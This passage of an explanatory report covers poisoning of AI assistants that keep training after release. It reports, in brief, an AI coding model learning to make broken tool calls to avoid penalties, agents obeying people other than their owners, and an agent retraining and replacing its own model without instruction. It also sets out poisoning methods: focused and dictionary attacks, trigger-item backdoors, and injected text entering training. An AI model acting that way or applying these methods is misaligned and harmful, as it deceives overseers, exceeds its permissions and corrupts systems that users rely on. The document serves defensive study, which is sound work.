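# Poisoning of AI assistants that keep updating their weights during deployment

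## How an assistant keeps training after release, and what it means to poison it

A weight-updating assistant is an AI assistant that keeps training after its release on material it meets in use: its users' emails and documents, the web pages they open, their conversations with it, and the ratings and corrections they give. Most assistants instead stay fixed from release until the next version, and anything they appear to remember about a user is text that software adds to the model's input when needed. Continued training can teach an assistant habits and preferences that are awkward to write down, but it also means that anyone who can get text to the assistant may write part of its training data. Security researchers call doing this deliberately to change the model's behaviour poisoning. Deleting a malicious email from an inbox does not reverse the change in a model that has already trained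 on it.

### Weights, gradient steps and adapters

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers inside it that training adjusts are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training compares the model's predictions with a text's actual continuation. If the model gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is tiny. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would respond to a small change. One gradient step moves all the weights a short way downhill:

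new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The developer sets a small learning rate, so a step on a single email usually changes the model little, but training takes many steps. Each step spreads its effect over all the weights being trained, so nobody can later find and remove the part that came from a certain email.

Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples, after the long first training on general text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a response, and a user, a checking program or another model scores it. The gradient step then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

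Fine-tuning every weight for every user would mean storing a full copy of the model per person. An adapter avoids this because it is a small set of added weights, trained for one user or task while the base model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model multiplies its input by a large table of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, with B a tall, thin table and A a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) proposes giving millions of people such adapters on top of one shared base, and lists as an advantage that an operator can test, roll back or retire an adapter without rewriting the base.

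A small adapter can do substantial harm. In a comparison that Mind Lab reports, a 32-billion-weight model with only 0.07 billion trainable adapter weights gained 33 percent of the available headroom on a hard science test, while a 1.5-billion-weight model with all its weights trained gained 25 percent. Mind Lab concedes that the comparison varies model size and training method together, so it does not isolate the cause. But the proposed explanation, that the adapter only needs to steer abilities the base model already has, is plausible. An attacker who influences the adapter could steer those abilities too.

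New training tends to damage what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes older training data into each update. Replay can also help a model learn more from little data, and *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly for that. The system keeps each recorded interaction in a buffer and draws batches from the buffer at random. With one of the paper's training methods, results improved as the limit on how long records stayed in the buffer rose to 25 gradient updates, but training became unstable at 50. A poisoned record in such a buffer may therefore be used in many updates.

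### One update, from collection to release

An update is one round of training on newly collected data that produces a new version of the model. Systems differ in the details, but the steps happen in much the same order.

Training after release begins with software around the assistant recording the inputs it receives and what it does in response. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each task its agent carries out, along with the agent's actions, a score from a second model and a version stamp. A filter then drops some of the records. MetaClaw's filter discards those that predate the latest change to the agent's written instructions, because their scores reflect how the agent behaved under the old instructions. This keeps the data current but doesn't screen out hostile data.

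Filters can also shape what the model learns in ways their designers did not intend. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer on live use and at first discarded every example with a broken tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. They fixed this by keeping those examples as negative examples.

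The developer then has to turn the surviving records into training examples. A conversation with a score attached is nearly ready to use. For a contract or a web page, the developer may train the model to predict the document's own text, or have another model write questions and answers about it. The second method deserves some suspicion because it can hide where the content came from. If a model writes ten question-and-answer pairs from one stranger's email, the training set gains ten items that look like the system's own work, unless the developer has attached the email's provenance to each pair (the record of where an item came from and who could have written it).

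Training consists of the gradient steps already described, with replay mixed in. It needs computing power, and some systems have to interrupt service to load the updated weights, so timing matters. MetaClaw trains when its user is away, which it infers from configured sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

A careful operator tests each new version before releasing it. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues ran each new version of Composer against a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench, and deployed it only if they saw no significant regressions. The whole cycle took about five hours. They kept it short because feedback on the current version is a cleaner training signal than feedback on an older one, but a short cycle also leaves little time for anyone to look at the data. The published algorithms for CLaaS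 and MetaClaw, however, have no check between the gradient step and serving the new weights.

### One shared model, one adapter per user, or changes thrown away

How far a poisoned item reaches depends mostly on which weights the update changes and who uses them afterwards.

An operator can retrain one shared model on everyone's data, as Cursor did with Composer. A successful attack then affects every user, but the attacker's text is diluted by a large amount of other text. Each Composer cycle drew on billions of tokens, so a 1,000-token message would make up at most about one millionth of the data. This dilution offers less protection if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned items rather than their share of the data. Experiments can test which matters.

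If each user has a separate adapter, poisoning it harms only that user, but the adapter also trains only on that user's data. A single outsider who writes to the user once a day may supply a noticeable part of that data. Team adapters are an intermediate case, where more colleagues and outside contacts can add to the training data and poisoning affects everyone on the team.

In test-time training, the system takes a few gradient steps on the current input before answering. In the version that matters here, it answers with the adjusted weights and then discards the changes, unlike an assistant that keeps its updates. The next request starts from the original model, so a hostile input can spoil only its own answer. An implementation that carries the adjusted weights over to the next request does not have this protection, and a defender should treat it like the other designs that keep their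 changes.

### Which systems update weights in late 2026

Marketing language is a poor guide to whether an assistant updates its weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" for stored memory, an agent's revised instructions and changed weights. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* notes that the first version of the benchmark Continual Learning Bench tested saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates weights.

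The best-known assistants keep notes on their users. ChatGPT remembers details about them, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code records their preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The assistants' weights do not change during a conversation, as Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* explains, and each new conversation starts from the same weights. But a provider that collects conversations and trains a later model on them is still using the shared design, with less frequent updates. First Person Labs, the start-up in Hornstein's headline, wants to make models more personal still. It could do this with either notes or weight updates, so its pitch alone is no evidence that it updates weights.

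Cursor is the clearest commercial case of the shared design. Before Composer, it had trained Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the Composer work to March 26, 2026. By November the company's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models and not Composer, so Cursor appears to have run the five-hour loop in the spring but may no longer run it. Customer service has a slower commercial loop. The start-up Trajectory logs the failures of support agents built by its customer Decagon and trains a new model on them as often as every week, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch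 a Startup to Build AI's Missing Feedback Loop*. Any member of the public who contacts one of these agents, for example to return a purchase, can therefore contribute training data.

Engram is the main company building adapters for teams. It launched in June 2026 with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI firm Harvey, Quartz (2026) reported. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe training per-team models on a workspace's documents and on people's interactions with agents there. They started with teams because teams have collected more context than individuals and keep it better organized, but Biderman sees every person's computer and phone as a later target. In the launch announcement carried by VCAonline, Notion's co-founder Simon Last spoke of "testing" the models, and the Microsoft 365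 work is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Engram also builds on a method called Cartridges, which trains a compact store of the model's internal working state for a set of documents. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the store is trained on the documents and people can't read it, so a defender should treat it as an adapter.

Open prototypes exist for individuals. CLaaS's *An assistant that improves with every interaction* offers a personal assistant on the messaging service Telegram. Its code page, kfallah's *CLaaS*, describes a loop in which written feedback on a response triggers a single adapter training step. A hosted version and learning from every message without explicit feedback are listed as "coming soon". MetaClaw and OpenClaw-RL update the model weights behind OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that connects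 to more than 20 messaging channels. When MetaClaw's agent fails at a task, another model writes a short new instruction, which takes effect immediately without changing the weights. MetaClaw also trains an adapter on records of later work. In tests by Xia and colleagues over simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4 to 40.6 percent.

On this evidence, an assistant that updates its weights overnight for a single user is probably a prototype. In commercial products, the risk of poisoning lies more in shared models and in adapters for teams.

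### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Poisoning means placing data where a model will train on it, to change the model's behaviour. The change may be constant, as when an assistant recommends one shop whenever the user wants to buy something. Or it may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an odd word, a common phrase or a situation, such as any request about a certain company. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so an evaluation that never includes the trigger gives the same scores before and after the poisoning.

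Training on hostile text is not enough to poison a model. In the CLaaS experiment, Fallah and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model on conversations with an attacker, a second model that kept adapting its messages to make the first break its rules. The best training method raised the share of cases in which the model kept the rules from 27.2 percent to 75.2 percent. Showing the model past examples in its context, without training it, gave 24.1 percent. The attacker wrote the prompts, but a separate checking program decided which responses earned a reward. To poison a model, an attacker needs some influence over which behaviour the training step reinforces. An attacker gets this influence easily when a system trains directly on the text of incoming documents, because the model learns to produce the attacker's own words. Attackers can also gain it through ratings.

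People most often confuse poisoning with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the assistant reads, such as a web page. These instructions act through the context and leave the weights unchanged, so the attack ends once the page is out of the context. If the assistant has saved the instructions in its notes, the attack can come back whenever software puts that note into the context again, but the note is still text that a person can find and delete.

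In an assistant that updates its weights, one message can be both a prompt injection and a poisoning attack. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction and the assistant obeys it. The log now holds the email and the assistant's response. If nothing marks that response as a failure, the nightly update may train on it as an example of good work, and the attack then affects the model as well as that one conversation. Even if the assistant ignores the instruction, the email may still go into training as a document. Blocking injections therefore helps against poisoning but does not replace control over what enters the training set.

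### Kinds of attack

The vocabulary for these attacks is older than language models. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack, such as poisoning, works through control over training data, while an exploratory attack, such as prompt injection, exploits a model's mistakes without altering the model. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack makes the system fail at its legitimate work. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one particular case to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of cases.

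They had classifiers such as spam filters in mind, where an integrity failure is a spam message let through and an availability failure is a good message blocked. An assistant can fail in more ways than that, but the axes carry over well enough:

| | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causative, targeted | After training, the assistant treats one fraudulent supplier's invoices as approved | After training, it files one person's messages as junk |
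| Causative, indiscriminate | After training, it no longer warns about suspicious links from anyone | After training, it botches so many ordinary requests that its owner gives up on it |
| Exploratory, targeted | Hidden text in a web page gets it to forward one document | Hidden text makes it leave one email out of today's summary |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | A form of wording gets many kinds of harmful request past its checks | A flood of messages crowds out everything else that day |

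Poison can look harmless, as in one of the spam examples from Barreno and colleagues. A spammer who plans a campaign first sends harmless messages that use the same words in a different order. The filter trains on them, learns to associate those words with good mail, and lets the real campaign through. Barreno and colleagues say the attack's main limitation is that the filter must retrain on these messages before the campaign begins. An assistant that updates every night nearly removes this limitation, because the attacker waits a day at most.

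They also insist on asking what the attacker can control. Someone who can write an email often cannot choose its label or score, and controls only some fraction of the data. Where they are unsure, they prefer to overestimate the attacker. For instance, they assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, which is true for open prototypes.

### The example assistant

The example throughout is an invented assistant that works for one person and takes in 300 items a day: emails, shared documents, web pages, and its owner's conversations and corrections. Every night it trains an adapter on the day's items and some older ones, while the base model stays fixed. It keeps the last 14 nightly versions of the adapter and deletes older ones. No known product matches this description exactly, but each part resembles something in the systems above.

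A stranger who gets one email a day into this stream supplies 1 in 300 of the new items, or 14 of 4,200 over 14 nights. Any of these emails may return through replay, even after the owner has deleted the original from the inbox. The assistant keeps only 14 saved versions, so after 14 updates, counting the first one that included a poisoned item, no version from before that item is left to restore.

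## What attacks on spam filters and recommenders showed

Long before anyone built a weight-updating assistant, spam filters learned from their users' mail, and shopping and video sites learned from their visitors' clicks. Strangers could add to both kinds of training data, and some could make money by doing so. Researchers have attacked these systems for about two decades. The systems are much simpler than language models, and one can work out by hand how a poisoned email changes a spam filter.

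### An early dispute over spam filters

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in good mail, then scores new messages from those counts. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who did much to popularise these filters, argued that spammers could not outweigh the incriminating words in their messages, because they would have to add words typical of each recipient's good mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, which differ from person to person. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions on poisoning tended to match the kind of filter people had. Two companies that warned of it sold other kinds of filter, while the people who dismissed it had Bayesian ones.

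Graham-Cumming tried his own attack on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He fed it 341,700 extra spam messages, each containing one made-up word, so that ordinary spam words would count as weaker evidence of spam. The filter's catch rate for real spam fell from 99.80 percent to just under 97 percent, so about 100 of 3,417 spam messages got through. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and recommended regular retraining as a defence.

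In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used a spam filter's retraining to make it throw out good mail. A spammer gains if the user loses so much good mail that he switches the filter off, and a company bidding for a contract gains if the customer's filter hides its rivals' bids.

Their attacks depend on what they call the contamination assumption, that the attacker can send emails on which the victim's filter will train. They restricted the attacker, who could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and whose emails the filter always trained on as spam. The assumption holds for an organisation that retrains, say weekly, on all the mail it receives. It also holds if somebody labels the training mail by hand. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker's emails really are spam and the damage comes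 from the words in them.

### What 101 emails do to a word's score

The filter in these experiments was SpamBayes, an open-source program with over 700,000 downloads, which sorts mail into spam, good mail and "unsure". For each word w, it calculates a raw score from the training mail:

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and h is the share of good emails that do. A word scores 0 if it appears only in good mail and 1 if it appears only in spam.

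Suppose the training set has 5,000 good emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails that each contain both of the words below. The rare word, which could be a small supplier's name, then appears in 101 of 5,101 spam emails (s = 0.0198) and 5 of 5,000 good ones (h = 0.001), so its score is 0.0198 / 0.0208, or about 0.95.

| | Rare word | Common word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good emails containing it | 5 | 500 |
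| Spam emails containing it before the attack | 0 | 50 |
| Raw score before the attack | 0 | 0.09 |
| Raw score after 101 attack emails | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Attack emails needed to bring the score to 0.5 | about 5 | 500 |

The rare word changes from evidence of good mail to strong evidence of spam, while the common word remains evidence of good mail but becomes weaker. A word is protected by the honest emails that contain it, because the attacker needs roughly as many emails to cancel them. Other mail has little effect. If the training set were twice as large but the rare word still appeared in only five good emails, 101 attack emails would again bring its score to 0.95. Rarely seen topics are therefore the easiest to steer, even when the filter has trained on a large volume of mail about other topics.

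SpamBayes moves each word's raw score P(w) towards a starting value x, especially when few training emails contain the word. It uses the formula f(w) = (c·x + n·P(w)) / (c + n), where n is the number of training emails containing the word and c sets the strength of the adjustment. This helps little against poisoning, because each attack email also raises n. With x = 0.5 and c = 1, the rare word's score still rises from 0.08 to 0.95.

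To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores farthest from 0.5, and merges their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent statistical tests:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, with H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

The function χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per word, and S uses the same expression as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). By default, SpamBayes labels a message good if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. If it judges a good email on ten words, five like the rare word and five like the common one, the attack raises I from almost 0 to 0.86, which changes the label from good to unsure. With six rare words and four common ones, I reaches 0.94 and the email is labeled spam.

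### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can raise the score of every word by sending emails that contain a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes with a list of 98,568 English words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible word. All three attacks made the filter useless with 101 emails, about 1 percent of a training set of 10,000. The Usenet list made it misclassify 36 percent of good mail.

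Barreno and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1 percent is about ten emails. Without an attack, SpamBayes recognised 97 percent of good mail as good. That fell to 66 percent with the English dictionary, 47 percent with the Usenet list and 4.6 percent with the ideal attack. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contains slang and common misspellings. Graham was therefore partly right, because a user's private words keep protecting their mail, but only as long as the attacker can't guess them.

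Measured in tokens, the attack was much larger than 1 percent of the mail. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack emails, or 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the English dictionary attack 7 times as many. These ratios imply that an ordinary email in the set had about 290 tokens, and an attack email over 300 times as many. A simple limit on length would have stopped these particular messages. A language model trains on every token, so if one had been trained on this mail, the attacker would have supplied more than 85 percent of its data.

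Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each training round, reasoning that the attack raises all scores together. This kept good mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all spam into the unsure category, even when only 1 percent of the mail was attack mail.

### The focused attack

The attack on a single email is more worrying for an assistant. The attacker guesses some of the words in a message the victim will receive, such as the company and product names in a rival's bid, and sends spam containing those words. The attack emails can be short because they don't need to include a whole dictionary.

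Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 5,000 ordinary emails and 300 attack emails, and repeated the experiment for 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's words, the attack changed how SpamBayes classified 60 percent of the targets. A partial guess is enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot and the scores of the other words fall only slightly. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

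The later experiments by Barreno and colleagues give cleaner figures. They attacked 35 targets in inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 percent attack mail:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target still good | Target unsure | Target in spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

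About ten attack emails can hide a message whose wording the attacker knows well. If the attacker knows the wording less well, the filter only marks most target messages as unsure, and how much this matters depends on whether the user checks the unsure folder. The focused attack is also harder to notice than the dictionary attack, because most other mail arrives as usual. The paper's defence, Reject On Negative Impact, removes training emails that make the filter less accurate on a sample of mail. It caught every dictionary attack email but only a minority of the focused ones.

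### Fake users on recommender sites

A recommender system chooses which products, films or videos to show each person. Many use collaborative filtering, which uses other people's behaviour to predict what a user will like. An attacker can open accounts, give top ratings to the item he wants to promote, and rate other items so that the accounts look like those of ordinary customers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked out how to choose those ratings well. They attacked matrix factorisation, a method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. Fake accounts cannot alter a real user's ratings, but they help to determine the item's numbers, and the system uses those for everyone. In the simplest case, with one number u per user and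 one number v per item, training sets

v = Σ(r × u) / (λ + Σu²)

where the sums run over everyone who rated the item, r is the rating, and λ is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large. Let u and λ equal 1, and let ratings run from −2 to 2. If an item's real ratings average zero, five fake ratings of 2 raise v to 0.91 when it has five real ratings, and to 0.02 when it has 500. The arithmetic differs from that of SpamBayes, but once again the attacker has the most influence where honest data is scarce.

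Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm and settings. Their method trains the recommender on a set of fake ratings, calculates how a small change to each rating would help the attacker, makes those changes and repeats. In the first version, each fake account rated items at random, and a simple statistical test could distinguish these accounts from real ones. A second version also rewarded ratings that resembled those of normal users. It did slightly less damage, but the same test could no longer detect the fake accounts.

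Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that uses a neural network. Using data from the music site Last.fm on which artists each user had tagged, they compared three attacks: one designed for that network, the older optimised attack by Li and colleagues, and fake accounts that chose their other items at random. Their own attack did best, but random choice did as well as Li and colleagues' attack when fake users numbered 5 percent of real ones. An attacker without much skill can therefore get a good part of the effect.

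These attacks need many accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a second item. Its fake accounts promote an item that the intended audience would like anyway, and link the target item to it. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to language models, because the recommender it attacks is one. The recommender is built from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained to write out the code of the next item token by token. The attacker adds invented histories in which a popular item comes just before the target, and the popular item then acts as the trigger of a backdoor.

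| Attack | Data | Attacker's share | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues' attack, as run by Huang and colleagues | Last.fm, unpopular artists | 5% fake users | Artist in the top ten of 1.18% of users, up from 0.03% |
| Huang and colleagues' own attack | Last.fm, unpopular artists | 5% fake users | 1.61%, up from 0.03% |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books | 0.1% fake users | Book in the top twenty of 1.14% of users; the closest older attack reached none |
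| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books | 0.05% fake users | 0.38%; the older attack again reached none |
| Zhang and colleagues | Amazon industrial products | 1% invented histories | Product in the top ten 43 percentage points more often after the trigger item |

Most of these effects are small in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues report that unpopular artists reached about 53 times as many users, but the Last.fm data had only 701 users, so some 35 fake accounts got an artist into the lists of about 11 real people. They also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Their figures still support the point about rarity, because the same attack increased the reach of randomly chosen artists only about tenfold, from 0.24 to 2.43 percent of users. Huang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items gain more because fewer similar items compete with them.

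The attack in the last row of the table had a much larger effect than the others because it used a trigger item. When Zhang and colleagues injected the same share of histories without the trigger, so that the target followed random items, the target's rate among the same users rose by 0.1 points instead of 43. The rise was 0.0 points instead of 33.5 on office products, and 1.3 instead of 9.8 on short videos. This is probably because 1 percent of the data has little effect on any one context when it is spread over all of them, but can make up a large part of the training data for the single context "just after this item". An attacker who needs the behaviour only in a narrow situation can get a much larger effect with the same effort, and the attack is hard to detect from the average quality of recommendations.

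### Evidence from live systems

Nearly all of these numbers come from experiments that researchers ran on their own machines with public datasets. Tzeng's group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette judged earlier attacks impractical on real social websites and developed one that it describes as practical. Mao and colleagues concede that even when an attack needs only a small share of fake users, the attacker still faces the cost of registering accounts and the risk that bot or fraud detection will catch them, neither of which they tested.

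Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested attacks on the live sites of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These sites recommended items that people had often visited together. An attacker could repeatedly visit a well-chosen item and the target in the same browser session until the site began to show the target beside that item. The attack requires no ratings or purchases. In one of the paper's worked examples, ten fake joint visits with each of two items are enough to put the target on both items' lists. Yang and colleagues ran the live tests for about 21 days and report that the attacks worked. The attacker has to outnumber the joint visits of one pair of items, so the site's overall size gives little protection. They suggest, among other remedies, counting only visits by registered users and showing rounded view counts, which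 makes attacks harder to plan.

Commercial manipulation of these signals is common. Campus Technology's *Cornell and Google Research How to Block Fake Social Engagement* (2016) describes a study of people who automate or buy likes and comments to improve a YouTube video's ranking. At one point in 2013, YouTube had as much traffic from bots as from people. VideoNuze's *The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views* recounts that some employees feared the fraud detector would begin to treat fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake. Engineers called this "the Inversion" and fixed the problem before it happened, so the episode shows only that a large company took the danger seriously.

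The attacks on Gmail are a clearer case of deliberate poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups had tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as not spam. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how far any of them moved the filter. These spammers could choose the label, which Nelson and colleagues assumed their attacker could not do.

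Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous example but weaker evidence about poisoned weights, because Microsoft has not published enough to show whether users' messages changed Tay's weights. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain what the vulnerability was. Some of the posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, which requires no training. Microsoft had also advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. That could mean that its weights changed, but stored phrases or recent conversation in its context could have had the same effect. Tay is still good evidence that users will try to corrupt a public chatbot.

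Systems that retrain to keep up with attackers face the same problem. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can poison the safety classifiers that AI companies retrain on fresh reports of attacks.

### What carries over to language models

The contamination assumption applies almost unchanged to an assistant that trains on incoming email. It holds even though every item is a genuine email with an accurate label, because the attacker chooses which words and claims appear together.

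The finding about rare topics probably applies to language models too. A model is trained on a lot of text about common subjects before deployment, so a few emails are unlikely to change what it has learned about, say, multiplication. But it starts with no information about the owner's new supplier. If the example assistant has seen five honest emails from that supplier, a stranger who sends one email a day about the supplier will have sent more than that within a week. In SpamBayes, that would be enough to turn the supplier's name from evidence of good mail into evidence of spam. The same arithmetic doesn't apply to an adapter, which is updated by gradient steps rather than word counts, so it would take experiments on language models to find out how many emails have a comparable effect.

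Attackers also do better when they can see results. In a 2004 experiment, Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 spam messages, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had got through. This let him find a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. Blocking remote images ended the attack. An assistant that answers strangers' emails, or opens links in them, may give an attacker much more feedback than a loaded image does.

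Other features of these systems do not carry over to language models. SpamBayes scores each word independently, so adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of another, and word order is irrelevant. An attacker can therefore poison it with a dictionary, but the same list would mostly teach a language model to continue lists of words. A language model can also learn combinations that SpamBayes cannot represent, such as treating a supplier's invoices as approved only when they mention a certain project. This gives the attacker more possible targets, and a defender can't check them all by looking up one word at a time.

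Repair is also much easier with a spam filter. SpamBayes stores counts, so a user who identifies the 101 attack emails can subtract them from the counts and recover exactly the filter that training without them would have produced, whatever order the emails arrived in. In a model trained by gradient steps, each step starts from weights that the earlier steps have changed, so a poisoned email also affects what the model learns from every honest email after it.

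## Listing who can put text into the training data

Someone building a weight-updating assistant needs to know who can modify its training data, so the first practical step is to list every source of training text and who can write to it. A spam filter trains only on its user's mail, but an assistant may also train on calendars, documents, code, web pages and its own earlier answers, and different people can write to each of these. Researchers seldom study how poisoned text gets into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature simply assumes an attacker who can modify the data. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, this is still the most common assumption.

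### The sources

The table below assumes an ordinary office worker's accounts, and a particular mail or calendar service may work differently. It omits ratings because they mostly score text that came from somewhere else.

| Source | Who can write to it | Cost to an outsider | Does the owner see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Almost nothing, if the message passes the spam filter | Usually the subject line, often not the whole body, and not hidden text |
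| Calendar invitations | Often anyone who has the address | Almost nothing | The title, but rarely the description |
| Shared documents | Anyone with permission to edit or comment, including through an open link | Nothing with an open link, otherwise a pretext for getting access | The document when it arrives, but few of the later edits |
| Chat | Members and guests of a channel, or any customer of a public support agent | An invitation or an account | Direct messages, but only part of a busy channel |
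| Code | Contributors, and the writers of any package the code uses | Publishing a package is free, but getting people to use it takes work | Changes that someone reviews, but almost never the inside of a package |
| Web pages | The site's owner, people who comment, and whoever buys the domain later | From nothing for a comment to the price of a domain | Pages the owner opened, but not those the assistant opened alone |
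| Tool outputs | Whoever wrote the text that the tool returns, such as a search result or a support ticket | Often only the effort of filling in a form | Rarely |
| The assistant's own past answers | Nobody directly, but any text in the context can influence them | The cost of getting text into the context | The final answer, but seldom the steps before it |

The last column matters because an owner can't report a bad item she has never seen. Tool outputs and pages that the assistant opens by itself have the least visible text, and they are also among the sources that strangers can reach most easily.

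A text written once can enter the training data several times. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which describes prompt injection as a kind of malware, notes that applications repeatedly retrieve stored emails, documents and calendar invitations. If the assistant logs each retrieval as a new record, an email it reads on five days may enter the training data five times. The developer can recognise these repeats by recording a fingerprint of the text as well as the time the assistant read it.

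The second column should list who could have written each item, which may not be the person it appears to come from. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, and some of the researchers tried to cause trouble. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to false identities. A familiar display name on a message is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it.

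The type of source also affects how a model responds to text while reading it. *TRACER* (2026) tested six versions of a model trained to resist malicious instructions in follow-up messages. The instructions succeeded 18 percent of the time on average in those messages and 53 percent when they arrived as retrieved documents. A developer who tests an assistant with hostile chat messages therefore learns little about how it handles hostile documents, so each row of the table needs its own tests.

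Access to the training tools also belongs on the list. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports that an agent doing routine software maintenance may retrain and replace its own model without being told to.

### How text becomes a training example

The simplest conversion is none at all: the model trains to predict the incoming text itself. This turns out to be a poor way to teach facts. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-weight model on short factual passages and then asked it questions without showing it the passages. They compared raw text with several kinds of model-written text:

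| Training data | Correct after training on one passage | Correct after training on 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and statements the model wrote from it | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements GPT-4.1 wrote from it | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Statements from the model after it had practised writing them | 47.0% | 43.8% |

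An attacker who wants to plant a false fact through raw text would therefore probably have to restate it in many ways. But raw text can change a model's behaviour even when it teaches few facts. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 series of twelve chat messages to four small open models. Each series became gradually more harmful and ended in a request the model should refuse. They compared keeping the weights fixed with updating an adapter by one gradient step on each of the first eleven messages, using only the user's words and never the model's answers. With the updates, the models carried out the final request more often, by an average of 13 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 15 to 31 percent.

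The conversation alone doesn't explain the rise, because both conditions received the same messages. As a further check, Feng and colleagues kept the messages but trained the adapter on other text: harmless text on the same topic, harmful text on a different topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. Each substitution removed most of the increase. They explain the effect with an approximation for how much the updates change the probability of an answer y:

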